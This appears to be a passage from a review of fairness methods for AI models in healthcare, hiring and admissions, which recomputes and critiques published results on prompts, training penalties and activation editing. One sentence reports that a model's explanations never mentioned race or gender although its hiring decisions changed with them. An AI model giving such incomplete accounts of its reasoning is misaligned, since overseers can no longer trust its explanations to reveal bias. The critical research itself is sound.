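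The researchers then added a fairness prompt that told the models to reason step by step, use only clinical evidence, ignore gender and race, and correct any demographic assumptions. In the table, the detection gaps are in percentage points, and "before" and "after" refer to adding this prompt.

| | Qwen2-VL before | Qwen2-VL after | Phi-3.5 before | Phi-3.5 after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
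| **Interviews** | | | | |
| Accuracy | 33.9% | 32.1% | 80.4% | 67.9% |
| Depressed people detected | 17 of 17 | 17 of 17 | 10 of 17 | 14 of 17 |
| Healthy people flagged | 37 of 39 | 38 of 39 | 4 of 39 | 15 of 39 |
| Gender gap in detection | 0 | 0 | 6.9 | 9.7 |
| **Coaching sessions** | | | | |
| Accuracy | 58.5% | 52.9% | 56.1% | 51.2% |
| Gender gap in detection | 7.1 | 41.7 | 8.6 | 22.9 |
| Racial gap in detection | 5.6 | 46.7 | 33.3 | 0 |

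The paper's table shows that Qwen2-VL's equal opportunity gap in the interviews was already zero before the fairness prompt, because the model flagged 54 of the 56 people in the test. The prompt changed only one answer from right to wrong, yet the paper says it produced perfect equal opportunity with a severe loss of accuracy. Phi-3.5-Vision did lose accuracy, and its gender gap widened slightly.

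In the coaching sessions, Qwen2-VL's accuracy differed by 19.6 points between men and other participants, while Phi-3.5-Vision had the larger racial gap in detection. Chiang and colleagues conclude that each model has its own kind of bias. But neither model was useful on these sessions, since calling every session depressed would also have been 58.5% accurate. With only 11 participants, one or two people could account for most of a gap. Qwen2-VL's figures from before and after the prompt aren't fully comparable either, since they cover 41 and 34 sessions. Phi-3.5-Vision's racial gap disappeared after the prompt, but by then its answers agreed with the labels less often than expected by chance, which Chiang and colleagues call "fairness through failure".

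The team also trained small classifiers on different combinations of transcript, voice and face data from the interviews. For Qwen2-VL, the gender gap in detection was 15.3 points with the transcript alone, 41.8 with facial data added and 30.6 with all three inputs. For Phi-3.5-Vision, the gaps were 25.0, 22.4 and 10.6 in the same order. Adding an input can therefore widen the gap in one model and narrow it in another. These figures are very rough, because if the 17 depressed people were split about evenly between women and men, one changed answer would move the gap by about 12 points.

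Finally, the researchers penalised the classifiers during training for relying on features closely linked to gender. Every penalised classifier labelled everyone "not depressed". This removed the detection gap and gave an accuracy of 69.6%, which only one of the 14 original classifiers beat. Both measures would have looked acceptable, even though the classifiers detected no one with depression. Other training methods may avoid this. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Depression Detection via Counterfactual Inference* (2025), for example, subtracts gender's estimated direct effect from an audio model's prediction.

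Simpler measurements may be fairer than features a network learns. In *Context Matters*, Bilalpur, Hinduja and colleagues (2026) detected depression from video of patients talking to clinicians. Hand-designed measures of face and head movement were more accurate and significantly fairer than learned features. However, only seven of the 50 patients were non-White.

### Whether another input narrows the gap

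*ERM-MinMaxGAP* (Pang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) provides a larger test of whether adding an input makes a model fairer, this time in emotion recognition. Models had to identify one of seven emotions in about 3,000 test clips of television dialogue in English, Japanese and German, first from speech alone and then from speech with a correct transcript. The gender gap below is the average difference between women and men, in percentage points, across four measures of performance. F1 is out of 100.

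| Model | F1, speech | F1, with transcript | Gap, speech | Gap, with transcript |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2-Audio | 34.9 | 34.6 | 5.5 | 4.4 |
| Voxtral-Mini-3B | 44.8 | 50.0 | 5.6 | 3.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini audio | 45.9 | 52.7 | 4.4 | 5.0 |
| Kimi-Audio-7B | 40.3 | 42.3 | 5.3 | 4.0 |
| Ultravox 0.4 | 27.4 | 32.5 | 1.9 | 4.9 |
| Qwen2-Audio, ordinary fine-tuning | 47.5 | 56.1 | 5.0 | 3.4 |
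| Qwen2-Audio, fine-tuning with penalty | 51.4 | 57.7 | 4.3 | 3.5 |

The transcript improved F1 in four of the five original models, but it also widened the gender gap in two of those four. The effect also varied by language. GPT-4o-mini's gap narrowed in English but widened in German and Japanese.

The last row shows the team's own training method. It adds a penalty to the average loss, a measure of how wrong the model's answers are. The penalty depends on the largest difference in loss between women and men in any language:

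training loss = average loss + λ × (largest gender difference in any language)²

The weight λ starts at zero, so the model first learns the task. After each check on separate data, λ rises if the gap is above a target of 0.02 and falls if it is below.

The method produced the highest F1 scores, but its effect on fairness is unclear. With speech alone, the gap was 0.6 points smaller than after ordinary fine-tuning, while with transcripts it was 0.1 points larger. The paper lists only one random seed, so differences this small could be due to chance. Fixing λ at 10 reduced the speech-only gap to 2.5 points, but again by making the model much worse, with F1 falling from 47.5 to 29.7.

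In *Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models*, Elobaid (2026) compared bias in image, video and audio tasks across four models that accept all three: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 3n, Qwen2.5-Omni and Phi-4 Multimodal, and concluded that audio tasks had the largest disparities. When identifying gender from voices in one dataset, Phi-4 was right for 95% of women and 1.7% of men. From faces in the same dataset, it was right for 55% of women and 42.5% of men. Gemini estimated age from voices correctly for 95% of people under 30 but for no more than 26% in any older group.

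The conclusion doesn't hold for every attribute. Three of the four models were also very poor at classifying dark skin in photos. Qwen2.5-Omni assigned the same middle skin type to 99.8% of the images in one dataset, which was correct only for people with a similar skin tone. Phi-4's result for voices has a similar cause, because the model answered "female" for almost everyone. These tasks also measure how well a model identifies a person's group, not how it treats that person.

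Speech transcription is closer to clinical use, because a transcription error changes the words the rest of the system receives. On longer recordings, Phi-4 transcribed 66% of English words correctly but almost none in Hindi or Indonesian. Gemini's accuracy ranged from 78% in Hindi to 89% in Spanish.

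## Removing bias through the training data and the training objective

Developers can try to prevent bias when they train or fine-tune a model, either by changing the training data or by changing the objective, which is the quantity that training minimises.

### Rebalancing, swapping and neutralising

The simplest change to the data is rebalancing. The developer either draws equal numbers of examples from each group (resampling) or makes each example from a small group count for more (reweighting). If 10% of the examples come from Black patients, giving each of those examples nine times the weight makes them count as much as all the others combined.

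Rebalancing the training data can only fix bias caused by unequal group sizes. In *FairLLaVA*, a study of models that write chest X-ray reports, White patients were by far the largest group, but the models almost always wrote their best reports for Black patients. Resampling nearly doubled the racial gap on one measure of report quality, from 8.0 to 15.3 points.

Counterfactual augmentation adds a copy of each text with its group terms swapped. "She reports low mood" then appears beside "he reports low mood" with the same label, so the pronoun no longer helps the model predict the answer. A careless swap produces impossible patients, such as a man with a complicated pregnancy. Swapping every text also makes each condition equally common in men and women in the training data, so the model can't learn real differences in prevalence from the pronoun.

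Neutralising instead replaces the terms with neutral ones, so names become "person1" and "person2", and "she" and "he" become "they". This avoids creating impossible patients but keeps every other difference between the groups' records.

### Anxiety in children's records

Ive, Bondaronek and colleagues (2025), in *A Data-Centric Approach to Detecting and Mitigating Demographic Bias*, tested neutralising on records from Cincinnati Children's Hospital. They matched each child who later received an anxiety diagnosis with a child of the same age and sex who did not. They fine-tuned a clinical language model, Clinical-BigBird, on the earlier notes, with separate models for ages 5, 8, 10, 12 and 15. The models were right 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On average, they missed 45% of the girls with anxiety and 36% of the boys.

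The team also tried removing the 20% of sentences with the least information. They scored each word higher if it was frequent in one child's notes but rare in other children's, then averaged the scores over each sentence. As a control, they removed 20% of sentences at random. The table shows how many percentage points more often the models missed anxiety in girls than in boys.

| Age | Original notes | Random removal | Filtered | Neutralised | Filtered and neutralised |
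| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 13 | 14 | 2 | 7 | 4 |
| 8 | 4 | 8 | 0 | 12 | 10 |
| 10 | 8 | 8 | 14 | 9 | 5 |
| 12 | 8 | 9 | 9 | 14 | 8 |
| 15 | 13 | 10 | 7 | 10 | 8 |

The paper's main claim is that its approach cut diagnostic bias by up to 27%. This figure refers to the equal opportunity gap, which, averaged across the five ages, fell 2.4 points from about 9. Filtering alone produced this drop, while neutralising alone slightly widened the average gap. The study was published in *Communications Medicine* in March 2026. The hospital's announcement, *International Team Advances Fairer, More Accurate AI for Children with Anxiety* (Cincinnati Children's, 2026), credits both steps for the 27%, which the preprint's results don't support.

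Even the effect of filtering is uncertain. Each test set included roughly 430 to 640 children with anxiety, so the gap at any one age has a margin of error of 8 or 9 points. Removing data at random, which should not have helped, moved the gap by up to 4 points. At age 5, where the improvement looks best, the gap closed because the model missed more boys (34% instead of 24%), while the share of girls it missed hardly changed.

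Ive and colleagues also report that filtering and neutralising together reduced the average gap between White children and others by 3.4 points. In their table, however, the average excess of missed cases among the other children rose from 5.2 points to 5.8.

Neutralising may have failed for several reasons. Names and pronouns made up only 3% of the words. The girls' notes came mostly from general, developmental and behavioural paediatrics, while the boys' often came from specialists such as neurologists, so the notes differed in content as well as pronouns. The team also tested the retrained models on the original notes, so a model trained on "they" was given "she" and "he".

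The boys' notes were about 500 words longer, which the team considers a likely source of the bias. But the models' input was limited to the equivalent of about 730 words per child, so the extra length can't have affected the models directly. Filtering may have worked by changing which sentences fitted within that limit.

### Adding a fairness penalty

Changing the objective usually means adding a penalty:

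total loss = task loss + λ × fairness penalty

The weight λ sets how much accuracy the developer will give up for fairness. If λ is too large, the model can keep the penalty low by becoming useless, as happened when Chiang and colleagues' penalised classifiers labelled everyone "not depressed".

The penalty can apply to unequal results, as in Pang and colleagues' emotion recognition model, or to what the model encodes. Adversarial training does the second. An extra network, the adversary, reads the main model's activations and tries to predict the patient's group. The two networks learn in turns. The adversary gets better at predicting the group, then the main model adjusts its activations to do its own task well and make the adversary fail:

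main model's loss = task loss − λ × adversary's loss

The method in *FairLLaVA* is closely related. It penalises mutual information, which measures how much the activations reveal about a patient's group and is zero if they reveal nothing. Nobody can calculate this exactly for thousands of activations, so the team estimates it with a classifier φ that learns to predict the group:

penalty = average of log φ(aᵢ | hᵢ) − average of log φ(aᵢ | hⱼ)

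Here aᵢ is the group of patient i, hᵢ is the model's activations for that patient, and hⱼ is its activations for a different patient. If the activations contain information about the group, φ assigns a higher probability to aᵢ when given hᵢ than when given hⱼ, and the penalty is positive. Otherwise, the two averages are equal.

The team applied the penalty to race, age and gender together while fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on MIMIC-CXR, the X-ray dataset used in Lotfinia and colleagues' study. The table shows GREEN scores, which are out of 100 and come from a language model that checks each report for clinically important errors. Each gap is the difference between the best and worst groups.

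| Training method | Overall score | Race gap | Age gap | Gender gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA-Rad (no correction) | 35.8 | 8.0 | 16.9 | 2.3 |
| Reweighting | 24.4 | 5.5 | 14.9 | 0.0 |
| Resampling | 34.6 | 15.3 | 16.1 | 1.2 |
| Adversarial classifier | 9.4 | 3.0 | 11.3 | 0.3 |
| FairLLaVA | 34.3 | 10.0 | 12.3 | 1.8 |

FairLLaVA kept most of the quality and narrowed the gaps for age and gender, but the race gap widened. The wider race gap may not be a real failure. On RadGraph-F1, which compares the findings and their locations with those in the radiologist's report, the race gap fell from 6.2 to 3.5. It also fell on GREEN, from 6.3 to 4.8, when the team compared only patients of the same age group and gender. The test set had 51 reports for Hispanic patients and 77 for Asian patients, so any gap between the best and worst racial groups is very noisy.

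The adversarial classifier produced small gaps, but its reports were too poor to be useful. The paper attributes this to training the classifier in advance and then freezing it, which could have led the main model to discard medical information along with the demographic cues. But doing the same with FairLLaVA's own classifier lowered the overall score only from 34.1 to 33.1 in a test on age. Freezing the classifier therefore explains little of the fall to 9.4, and poor tuning may explain more.

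### Combining several methods

*FairEnc* (Elhabebe, El-Baz and Liu, 2026) combined augmentation, neutralising, a mutual information penalty and adversarial training in a CLIP-style model that detects glaucoma from retinal images. The clinical notes paired with the training images often begin with a description such as "81-year-old white, non-Hispanic male". The language model Qwen rewrote each note once without demographic details and five times with random ones. Training then pushed the glaucoma model to encode all versions of a note in nearly the same way.

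The table compares the result with CLIP on a US dataset, with no extra training for the diagnosis itself. The gaps are in equalized odds, measured in percentage points and averaged over three training runs.

| | CLIP | FairEnc |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AUROC | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Race gap | 13.0 | 7.0 |
| Gender gap | 8.2 | 5.3 |
| Language gap | 14.0 | 11.6 |
| Ethnicity gap (Hispanic or not) | 6.9 | 11.0 |

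Accuracy improved and three of the gaps narrowed, but the gap between Hispanic and non-Hispanic patients grew. On images from Egypt, FairEnc had the smallest gaps of the six methods compared, but a lower AUROC than CLIP.

Rewriting the notes seems to have reduced the average gap, which was about 13 points when training included the original notes and 8 or 9 when it used only rewritten ones. Neutralising worked better here than in the anxiety study, perhaps because these notes stated race and ethnicity outright and Qwen removed the whole description.

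However, the gains depend heavily on the adversarial weight. The four gaps averaged 8.7 points with a weight of 1, but 14.2 when Elhabebe and colleagues halved it and 16.0 when they doubled it. Plain CLIP averaged 10.5, so both of the other weights made the model less fair than no correction. There is no obvious reason why both a weaker and a stronger penalty should do so much worse, and part of the advantage at 1 may be luck.

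### Reweighting the questions on a depression scale

Cheong, Bangar and colleagues (2025), in *U-Fair*, changed the task loss itself. Their model detects depression from interviews by predicting a person's answer to each of the eight PHQ-8 questions, then adding up the answers. Some questions are harder to predict for women and others for men, so the model learns a separate weight for each question and gender. Its loss is the average over women and men of

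sum over the eight questions of (L / σ² + log σ)

where L is the prediction loss for one question and gender, and σ is a learned number that stands for how uncertain that prediction is. A large σ shrinks the question's weight, 1/σ², and the log σ term stops the model from making every σ enormous. For a given L, the expression is smallest when σ² = 2L, so the weight settles at 1/(2L). A question with twice the loss gets half the weight.

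The method therefore gives less weight to whatever is hard to predict, even if it is hard for only one gender. The formula does not require equal detection rates, but Cheong and colleagues expect fairness to follow indirectly, because neither gender's noisiest questions can dominate the training.

They tested the method on DAIC-WOZ, a subset of the Distress Analysis Interview Corpus, and its extended version, E-DAIC. Each ratio below is the detection rate for women divided by the rate for men, so 1 means equal opportunity.

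| Method | F1, DAIC-WOZ | Ratio, DAIC-WOZ | F1, E-DAIC | Ratio, E-DAIC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single task | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Eight questions, equal weights | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.45 | 0.81 |
| Weights by question only | 0.29 | 1.70 | 0.27 | 2.31 |
| U-Fair | 0.54 | 1.46 | 0.45 | 1.00 |

U-Fair clearly beat weighting by question alone, but on DAIC-WOZ, equal weights came closer to parity with almost the same F1. On E-DAIC, U-Fair reached exact parity in detection, but it found only 45% of depressed people, compared with 87% for the single-task model. Its equalized odds ratio was still 5.00, where 1 is ideal.

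The paper also reports 90% accuracy for U-Fair on E-DAIC, which is hard to believe. U-Fair detected 45% of the depressed participants, and 46% of its positive answers were correct. A model with those results could be 90% accurate only if about 9% of the participants were depressed. In the E-DAIC test set that Chiang and colleagues used, 17 of 56 participants (30%) were depressed. Cheong and colleagues say that they did not significantly improve the trade-off between fairness and accuracy.

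### Subtracting gender's direct effect

*Mitigating Gender Bias in Depression Detection via Counterfactual Inference* corrects for bias when the model is used, although the model has to be trained in a way that allows this. The paper assumes that gender affects the prediction in two ways. Depression may sound different in women and men, which is useful information. But the model can also infer the diagnosis directly from gender, because 38% of the women in the training data were depressed, compared with 24% of the men.

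One small network learns to predict depression from gender alone, and a larger one learns from the voice and gender together. Training combines their scores, so the small network should absorb the shortcut. For a new patient, the model computes

corrected score = score(gender, voice) − score(gender, no voice)

where a learned constant replaces the larger network's output in the second term. Suppose a woman's gender adds 0.4 to her score and her voice adds 0.3. The model subtracts the 0.4 and judges her on the 0.3. (The real calculation passes each sum through a curve before subtracting, so the cancellation need not be exact.)

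The researchers tried this on two audio models and compared it with sub-sampling, which keeps equal numbers of depressed women, healthy women, depressed men and healthy men. They trained on 142 people from DAIC-WOZ and tested on 47. Because the training data included only 19 depressed men, sub-sampling left 76 people for training. The paper gives only summary scores, but the test set is small enough to work out the counts from them.

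| Model and method | Depressed women detected | Depressed men detected | Healthy people flagged | Correct overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First model, no correction | 5 of 7 | 2 of 7 | 8 of 33 | 32 of 47 |
| First model, sub-sampling | 3 of 7 | 3 of 7 | 8 of 33 | 31 of 47 |
| First model, counterfactual inference | 3 of 7 | 4 of 7 | 7 of 33 | 33 of 47 |
| Second model, no correction | 6 of 7 | 4 of 7 | 5 of 33 | 38 of 47 |
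| Second model, sub-sampling | 4 of 7 | 5 of 7 | 6 of 33 | 36 of 47 |
| Second model, counterfactual inference | 5 of 7 | 6 of 7 | 5 of 33 | 39 of 47 |

The paper describes the method as improving both fairness and accuracy, but each model classified only one more person correctly. After the correction, the first model identified two more depressed men but missed two more depressed women. The correction also overshot, taking the first model from flagging women 2.6 times as often as men to flagging them 0.72 times as often, although depression was about equally common in the women and men tested. In the second model, this ratio fell from 1.9 to 0.75.

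These results can't confirm the paper's claim that its method cuts the link between gender and the diagnosis. The larger network still receives the person's gender, and could infer it from the voice even if it didn't.

### Editing and unlearning

Model editing and unlearning change the weights of a trained language model without repeating its training. BiasEdit (2025) trains small networks to calculate changes to selected weights, so that the model assigns about equal probability to a stereotyped sentence and its opposite. BiasUnlearn (2025) trains a model to unlearn stereotyped sentences while retaining the opposite ones. Both methods have to preserve the model's general language ability, because the same weights are also used for ordinary text. BiasEdit adds a term to its loss for this purpose. Both papers report little damage to that ability, but their main tests use benchmarks of stereotyped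 sentences, and a model that does well on these may still diagnose patients differently depending on their demographic group.

### Why a removed attribute can remain

If an adversary fails to predict a patient's group, another model may still be able to. Suppose two activations, x and y, always have the same sign for women and opposite signs for men, and each is positive half the time in both groups. Neither x nor y alone indicates gender, and no linear probe can separate the groups. But the product of x and y is positive for every woman and negative for every man, so a small neural network could easily learn the difference. Sharma found the same problem with age in the glaucoma study.

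*Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) showed that gender bias can remain in word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words, after they have been debiased. Earlier researchers had tried to debias embeddings by removing the direction that separates "he" from "she". Afterwards "nurse" was no closer to "he" than to "she", but it was still close to other words that had been associated with women, such as "receptionist", and a classifier could use such patterns to recover a word's original gender association. Similarly, the clinic, the symptoms and the writer's style in clinical notes can still act as proxies for a patient's sex after the pronouns are removed.

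### Letting clinicians choose the measure

All of these methods require someone to decide which gap should shrink. Sogancioglu and colleagues asked people with experience in psychiatry or clinical psychology to consider two models, one that predicts violent incidents on Dutch psychiatric wards and one that recognises depression in US intensive-care notes. Participants rated four measures from "not a relevant measure" to "must be satisfied": how often the prediction flips when the pronouns in a note change, and the differences between men and women in detection rate, false-alarm rate and F1. They also chose between pairs of imaginary models that were each fair in a different way. The team had planned a short survey but switched to a longer interview because several of the ideas needed explaining. Detection rates were easier to discuss under their clinical name, sensitivity.

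The choice of measure matters because the measures can conflict. In the violence data, 12.4% of the men's records and 7.5% of the women's involved an incident. A hypothetical model might detect 60% of incidents and wrongly flag 10% of the other records for both sexes. Its F1 score, which the study averages over incidents and non-incidents, would be 0.72 for men and 0.68 for women. Both error rates are the same for men and women, but a developer who looked only at F1 would see a bias against women. Closing that gap without changing the results for men would mean detecting more of the women's incidents or wrongly flagging fewer of their other records, and either would make the error rates unequal.

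Sogancioglu and colleagues then tested several correction methods on both tasks, using simple classifiers built on averaged word vectors. In some cases, a method improved several measures but failed the one the clinicians considered most important.

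## Correcting a finished model with instructions or by editing its activations

Most hospitals and employers use a model that someone else trained, and they can't repeat the training. They can still change the instructions in the prompt, which is possible with any model. If they can download the weights, they can also change the model's activations while it runs.

### Telling a model to ignore race and sex

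The simplest correction is to add a sentence to the prompt. In *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, Nguyen and Tan (2025) tried several such sentences on two small open-weight models, Gemma 2B Instruct and LLaMA 3.2 3B Instruct. The models decided whether to admit fictional applicants to a university. Each profile included the applicant's grades, student clubs, recommendation letters and a name that suggested a race.

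To measure bias, the researchers tested each profile with an Asian, a Black, a Latino and a White name, and counted each "yes" as 1 and each "no" as 0. The bias score is the standard deviation of the four decisions, averaged over all profiles and multiplied by 100. It is 0 if the name never changes the decision and 50 if the decisions always split two against two. Part of the score may reflect reactions to individual names rather than to race.

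Gemma's score was 13.54 without a fairness instruction. Adding "Do not discriminate against applicants based on race, gender, or religion" raised it to 19.60 and cut the acceptance rate from about 55% to 30%. Adding that discrimination is illegal and unethical raised the score further, to 23.07. A sentence rejecting affirmative action lowered the score to 0, but only because Gemma then rejected everyone. Most of the instructions made LLaMA accept nearly everyone, which also gives a score near 0.

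Larger models can react unpredictably too. *EQUITRIAGE* tested five models on 9,346 pairs of emergency cases based on US hospital records. The two cases in each pair differed only in the patient's gender and first name. The models rated the urgency of each case from 1 to 5. One prompt instructed them to use only clinical severity and not to let demographics influence their judgment. In the table, the gap is the share of pairs in which the woman was rated less urgent minus the share in which the man was. It is calculated from the paper's flip rates and ratios. A negative gap means that men were rated less urgent more often.

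| Model | Flip rate, ordinary prompt | Flip rate, fairness instruction | Gap, ordinary prompt | Gap, fairness instruction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 11.7% | 1.7 | 0.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.3% | 4.4 | 4.1 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 34.3% | −0.5 | 0.8 |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 38.1% | 0.5 | −4.2 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 48.9% | −1.8 | −1.0 |

Mistral's flips went almost equally in both directions, as they would if the instruction had only made it less consistent, so they don't support the paper's conclusion that the instruction made it more sensitive to gender. The paper draws the same conclusion about GPT-4.1-Nano, which did develop a gap, about as large as DeepSeek's but against men. The instruction reduced Gemini's gap against women, which was the second largest, but barely changed DeepSeek's, which was the largest.

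In another condition of the same study, the researchers removed the patient's name, age and gender and replaced the pronouns with "they". This should make the two versions of each case identical, so any remaining flips come from the model's instability. The flip rate was 0.5% for Gemini and 4.8% for GPT-4.1-Nano, but 11.9% for DeepSeek, 13.5% for Mistral and 63.5% for Nemotron, even at a temperature of zero. Instability could therefore account for most of the flips in those last three models, although it can't explain why DeepSeek's flips went against women twice as often as against men. Age matters for urgency, and all five models agreed less with the human triage levels when these details were removed.

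Instructions don't always remove bias. In *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), writing style affected the marks two models gave, even though the prompt told them not to penalise grammar, spelling or informal language. An instruction about race may also do little when the cue is indirect, since the open-weight models in the ImplicitBBQ tests were much less cautious when traits implied a group than when the group was named.

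The best evidence that anti-bias instructions are fragile comes from hiring. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave models real résumés for IT jobs under names that suggested different races and genders. They tried four anti-bias instructions, from a one-line legal reminder to several paragraphs on equal opportunity. In a simple test, the rates at which the four open-weight models recommended Black and White applicants for interview differed by no more than 2 percentage points. When the researchers added the company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from Meta's careers page, the gap in Mistral Small 24B grew from 2 points to 11. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had gaps of 6 to 9 points.

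Across all the realistic settings, the gaps reached 12 points and always favoured Black applicants over White ones and women over men. Deleting the language about diversity from Meta's page made little difference, though that language was an obvious possible cause.

Part of the explanation may be that few decisions in the simple test were close, since the four open-weight models accepted 86% to 95% of applicants. All four accepted fewer in the realistic test, and Mistral's rate fell from 87% to 40%. The extra details may have made more decisions borderline, and in the eating-disorder study a cue had the most effect on borderline decisions. Karvonen and Marks did not test this explanation, but if it is right, an instruction can appear to work only because few cases are close enough for bias to change the decision.

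### Asking a model to reason first

Another common instruction is to reason step by step before answering. Horiuchi, Tatekawa and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology*, tested this on 286 quiz cases from the journal *Radiology*. They described each patient as a man or a woman from one of four racial or ethnic groups. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash diagnosed every version three times, both from the images and from a written description of them.

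The basic prompt asked for the most probable diagnosis. A second prompt told the model to repeat the diagnosis ten times and reconcile the results. The study calls this self-consistency, though the term normally means collecting several separate answers and taking the most common one. The third prompt, chain of thought, told the model to think step by step. The researchers found ten significant differences in accuracy between races or sexes with the basic prompt, four with self-consistency and none with chain of thought. They concluded that chain of thought may help reduce bias.

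The counts don't support that conclusion, because they don't measure how large the differences were. The study made 288 comparisons, 96 for each prompt, and did not correct for multiple comparisons. It found 14 significant results, about as many as chance alone would produce.

The comparisons overlap heavily, so counts of ten and zero significant results are less unusual than they would be if the comparisons were independent. For example, with images and the basic prompt, Gemini diagnosed 28.9% of cases correctly when the patient was a Hispanic woman. That score differed significantly from the scores for White women, Black women and Hispanic men, which accounts for three of the ten significant results. Three other unusual scores account for two results each.

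A count also treats results just above and just below the 5% threshold as completely different. When GPT-5 saw the images, its odds of a correct diagnosis for Black women were 0.90 times those for White women with the basic prompt (p = 0.0496) and 0.95 times with chain of thought (p = 0.40). Only the first difference counts, although the change from 0.90 to 0.95 is well within the margin of error.

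The size of the gaps is more informative. The study's accuracy table can be used to calculate the gap between the best and worst racial groups for each model, sex and type of input. These gaps average 1.9 percentage points with the basic prompt, 1.6 with self-consistency and 1.5 with chain of thought. Judging by the study's confidence intervals, chance alone would produce an average of roughly 1.7. The study therefore offers little evidence of racial bias under any of the prompts, so it can't show that reasoning reduces it.

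Reasoning has mixed results where there is a clearer effect to reduce. In *EQUITRIAGE*, step-by-step instructions raised the flip rate in four of the five models, and DeepSeek's rose from 12.0% to 57.5%. All five models' ratings agreed less with human triage. Gemini's flip rate stayed the same, but only because it gave 93% of patients the most urgent rating.

Reasoning worked better in *Artificial Intolerance*, the study of stigmatising language in patients' notes. For each of four conditions, the researchers set reasoning to a high level in the model that the language affected most. This reduced the shift towards less intensive treatment but didn't remove it, and it helped less as the number of stigmatising phrases grew.

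In Karvonen and Marks's hiring tests, reasoning removed the racial gap that Meta's description had caused in the commercial models. The gap came back when the prompt also included an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, so an organisation that tested reasoning under one set of hiring instructions could be wrong about its effect under another. The models' explanations never mentioned race or gender, even for the 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the applicant's identity.

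### Asking a model to correct its own answer

A model can also answer first, then check its answer for bias and correct it. Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Debias*, tested this with four open-weight models on eight benchmarks, six for bias and two for general reasoning. Self-correction lowered the models' average scores by 6.5 to 13.5 points. Qwen3-8B lost the most, falling from 77.5 to 64.0, largely because its score on one bias benchmark fell from 72.4 to 20.6. A few scores improved. For example, Llama 3.1 8B rose from 33.5 to 57.8 on a benchmark of stereotyped questions, though its overall average still fell.

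To see why correction fails, Feng and colleagues forced models to begin with a biased step, such as the claim that a chief executive needs to be dominant. In 12% to 33% of cases, the models then wrote a word such as "wait" or "but", which suggested they were reconsidering. They usually reached the biased conclusion anyway. The researchers say this happens because a model generates each word based on the words before it, so an early assumption tends to shape everything that follows.

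They then trained Qwen3-8B to correct itself. Each training example had a question x, a biased answer y⁻, a good answer y⁺ and an instruction t to remove the bias. The first stage minimised

loss = −log P(y⁺ | x) − log P(y⁺ | x, y⁻, t)

The first term trains the model to give the good answer immediately, and the second trains it to reach that answer after seeing the biased one. Later stages trained the model to prefer the corrected reasoning from the point where the bias began. The model also produced new training examples, and the researchers kept those on which its repeated revisions settled on one answer.

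After training, the model averaged 81.7 without self-correction and 82.1 with it, up from 77.5 originally. Self-correction no longer did harm, but it added only 0.4 points, so nearly all of the improvement came from the training itself. The improvement is only partly about bias, because about 70% of it came from two benchmarks, and one of those, ARC-Challenge, consists of school science questions.

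The clearest gain was on BBQ, where errors on 1,000 questions fell from 89 to 26, and errors with stereotyped reasoning fell from 26 to 6. However, the training data included 10,000 BBQ samples, so these results don't show that the model would correct a biased diagnosis.

*Artificial Intolerance* reported a test closer to clinical use, in which each model rewrote the patient's note in neutral language before making a decision. Rewriting worked less well than reasoning about the original note, even though the instructions defined the kinds of stigmatising language to remove.

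### Moving activations to a neutral point

An instruction relies on the model to leave race out of its decision, whereas activation editing changes the information about race available to the model. Karvonen and Marks used affine concept editing, which moves every activation to the same neutral position between two groups.

They began with 116 synthetic scenarios about hiring, credit and similar decisions, in which the person's race and gender varied. At each layer, they averaged the activations for Black and for White people, which gave two long lists of numbers, r₊ and r₋. The difference between these averages, scaled to a length of 1, is the direction u. The projection of an activation v onto this direction, written v·u, measures how far along it v lies. The neutral point b is halfway between the two groups' projections:

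b = ½(r₊·u + r₋·u)

The edit then replaces v with

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

Suppose the two group averages have projections of 4 and −1 onto u, so the midpoint is (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5. If an activation has a projection of 3, the edit subtracts 1.5 times u. If the projection is −2, the edit adds 3.5 times u. Both activations then have a projection of 1.5, and the rest of each activation is unchanged.

Setting the projection to zero would be simpler, but in this example zero is much closer to the second group's average than to the first's, so everyone would look more like a member of the second group. Zeroing can also push activations outside the model's normal range. In preliminary tests, it severely impaired the Gemma-3 models.

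The researchers edited one direction for race and one for gender, at every layer and every token. They divided each component of the difference by its standard deviation before scaling it, to keep a few very large components from dominating. As a result, u no longer points exactly from one group's average to the other's, so the edit can leave some of the difference between the groups.

Even so, the edit worked well on hiring decisions. It kept the gaps in all four open-weight models below 2.5 percentage points, and usually below 1, with descriptions of either Meta or General Motors and with the rule to accept only the top 10%. The directions came from short synthetic scenarios but worked on real résumés.

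The edit also worked when the cue was a college instead of a name. Some anonymous résumés listed an alumni network at Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black colleges, and others listed one at Georgetown or Emory. Before the edit, the models favoured applicants from the historically Black colleges. Editing the race direction removed most of the gap. A college can also signal prestige or location, but this result suggests that race was a large part of the signal.

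### Finding a race subspace by swapping activations

Nguyen and Tan searched for the part of the activations through which race affects a decision. They called it a race subspace, meaning a set of directions within the larger space of possible activations.

The search uses pairs of applicants. One pair consists of Scott, who has a grade average of 3.46 and two strong letters, and Deandre, who has an average of 1.61 and one letter. The researchers first ask the model about an applicant with Scott's qualifications and Deandre's name, which gives the target answer. They then run the two original applications and copy part of Deandre's activations into Scott's:

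new activation = (Scott's activation outside the subspace) + (Deandre's activation inside it)

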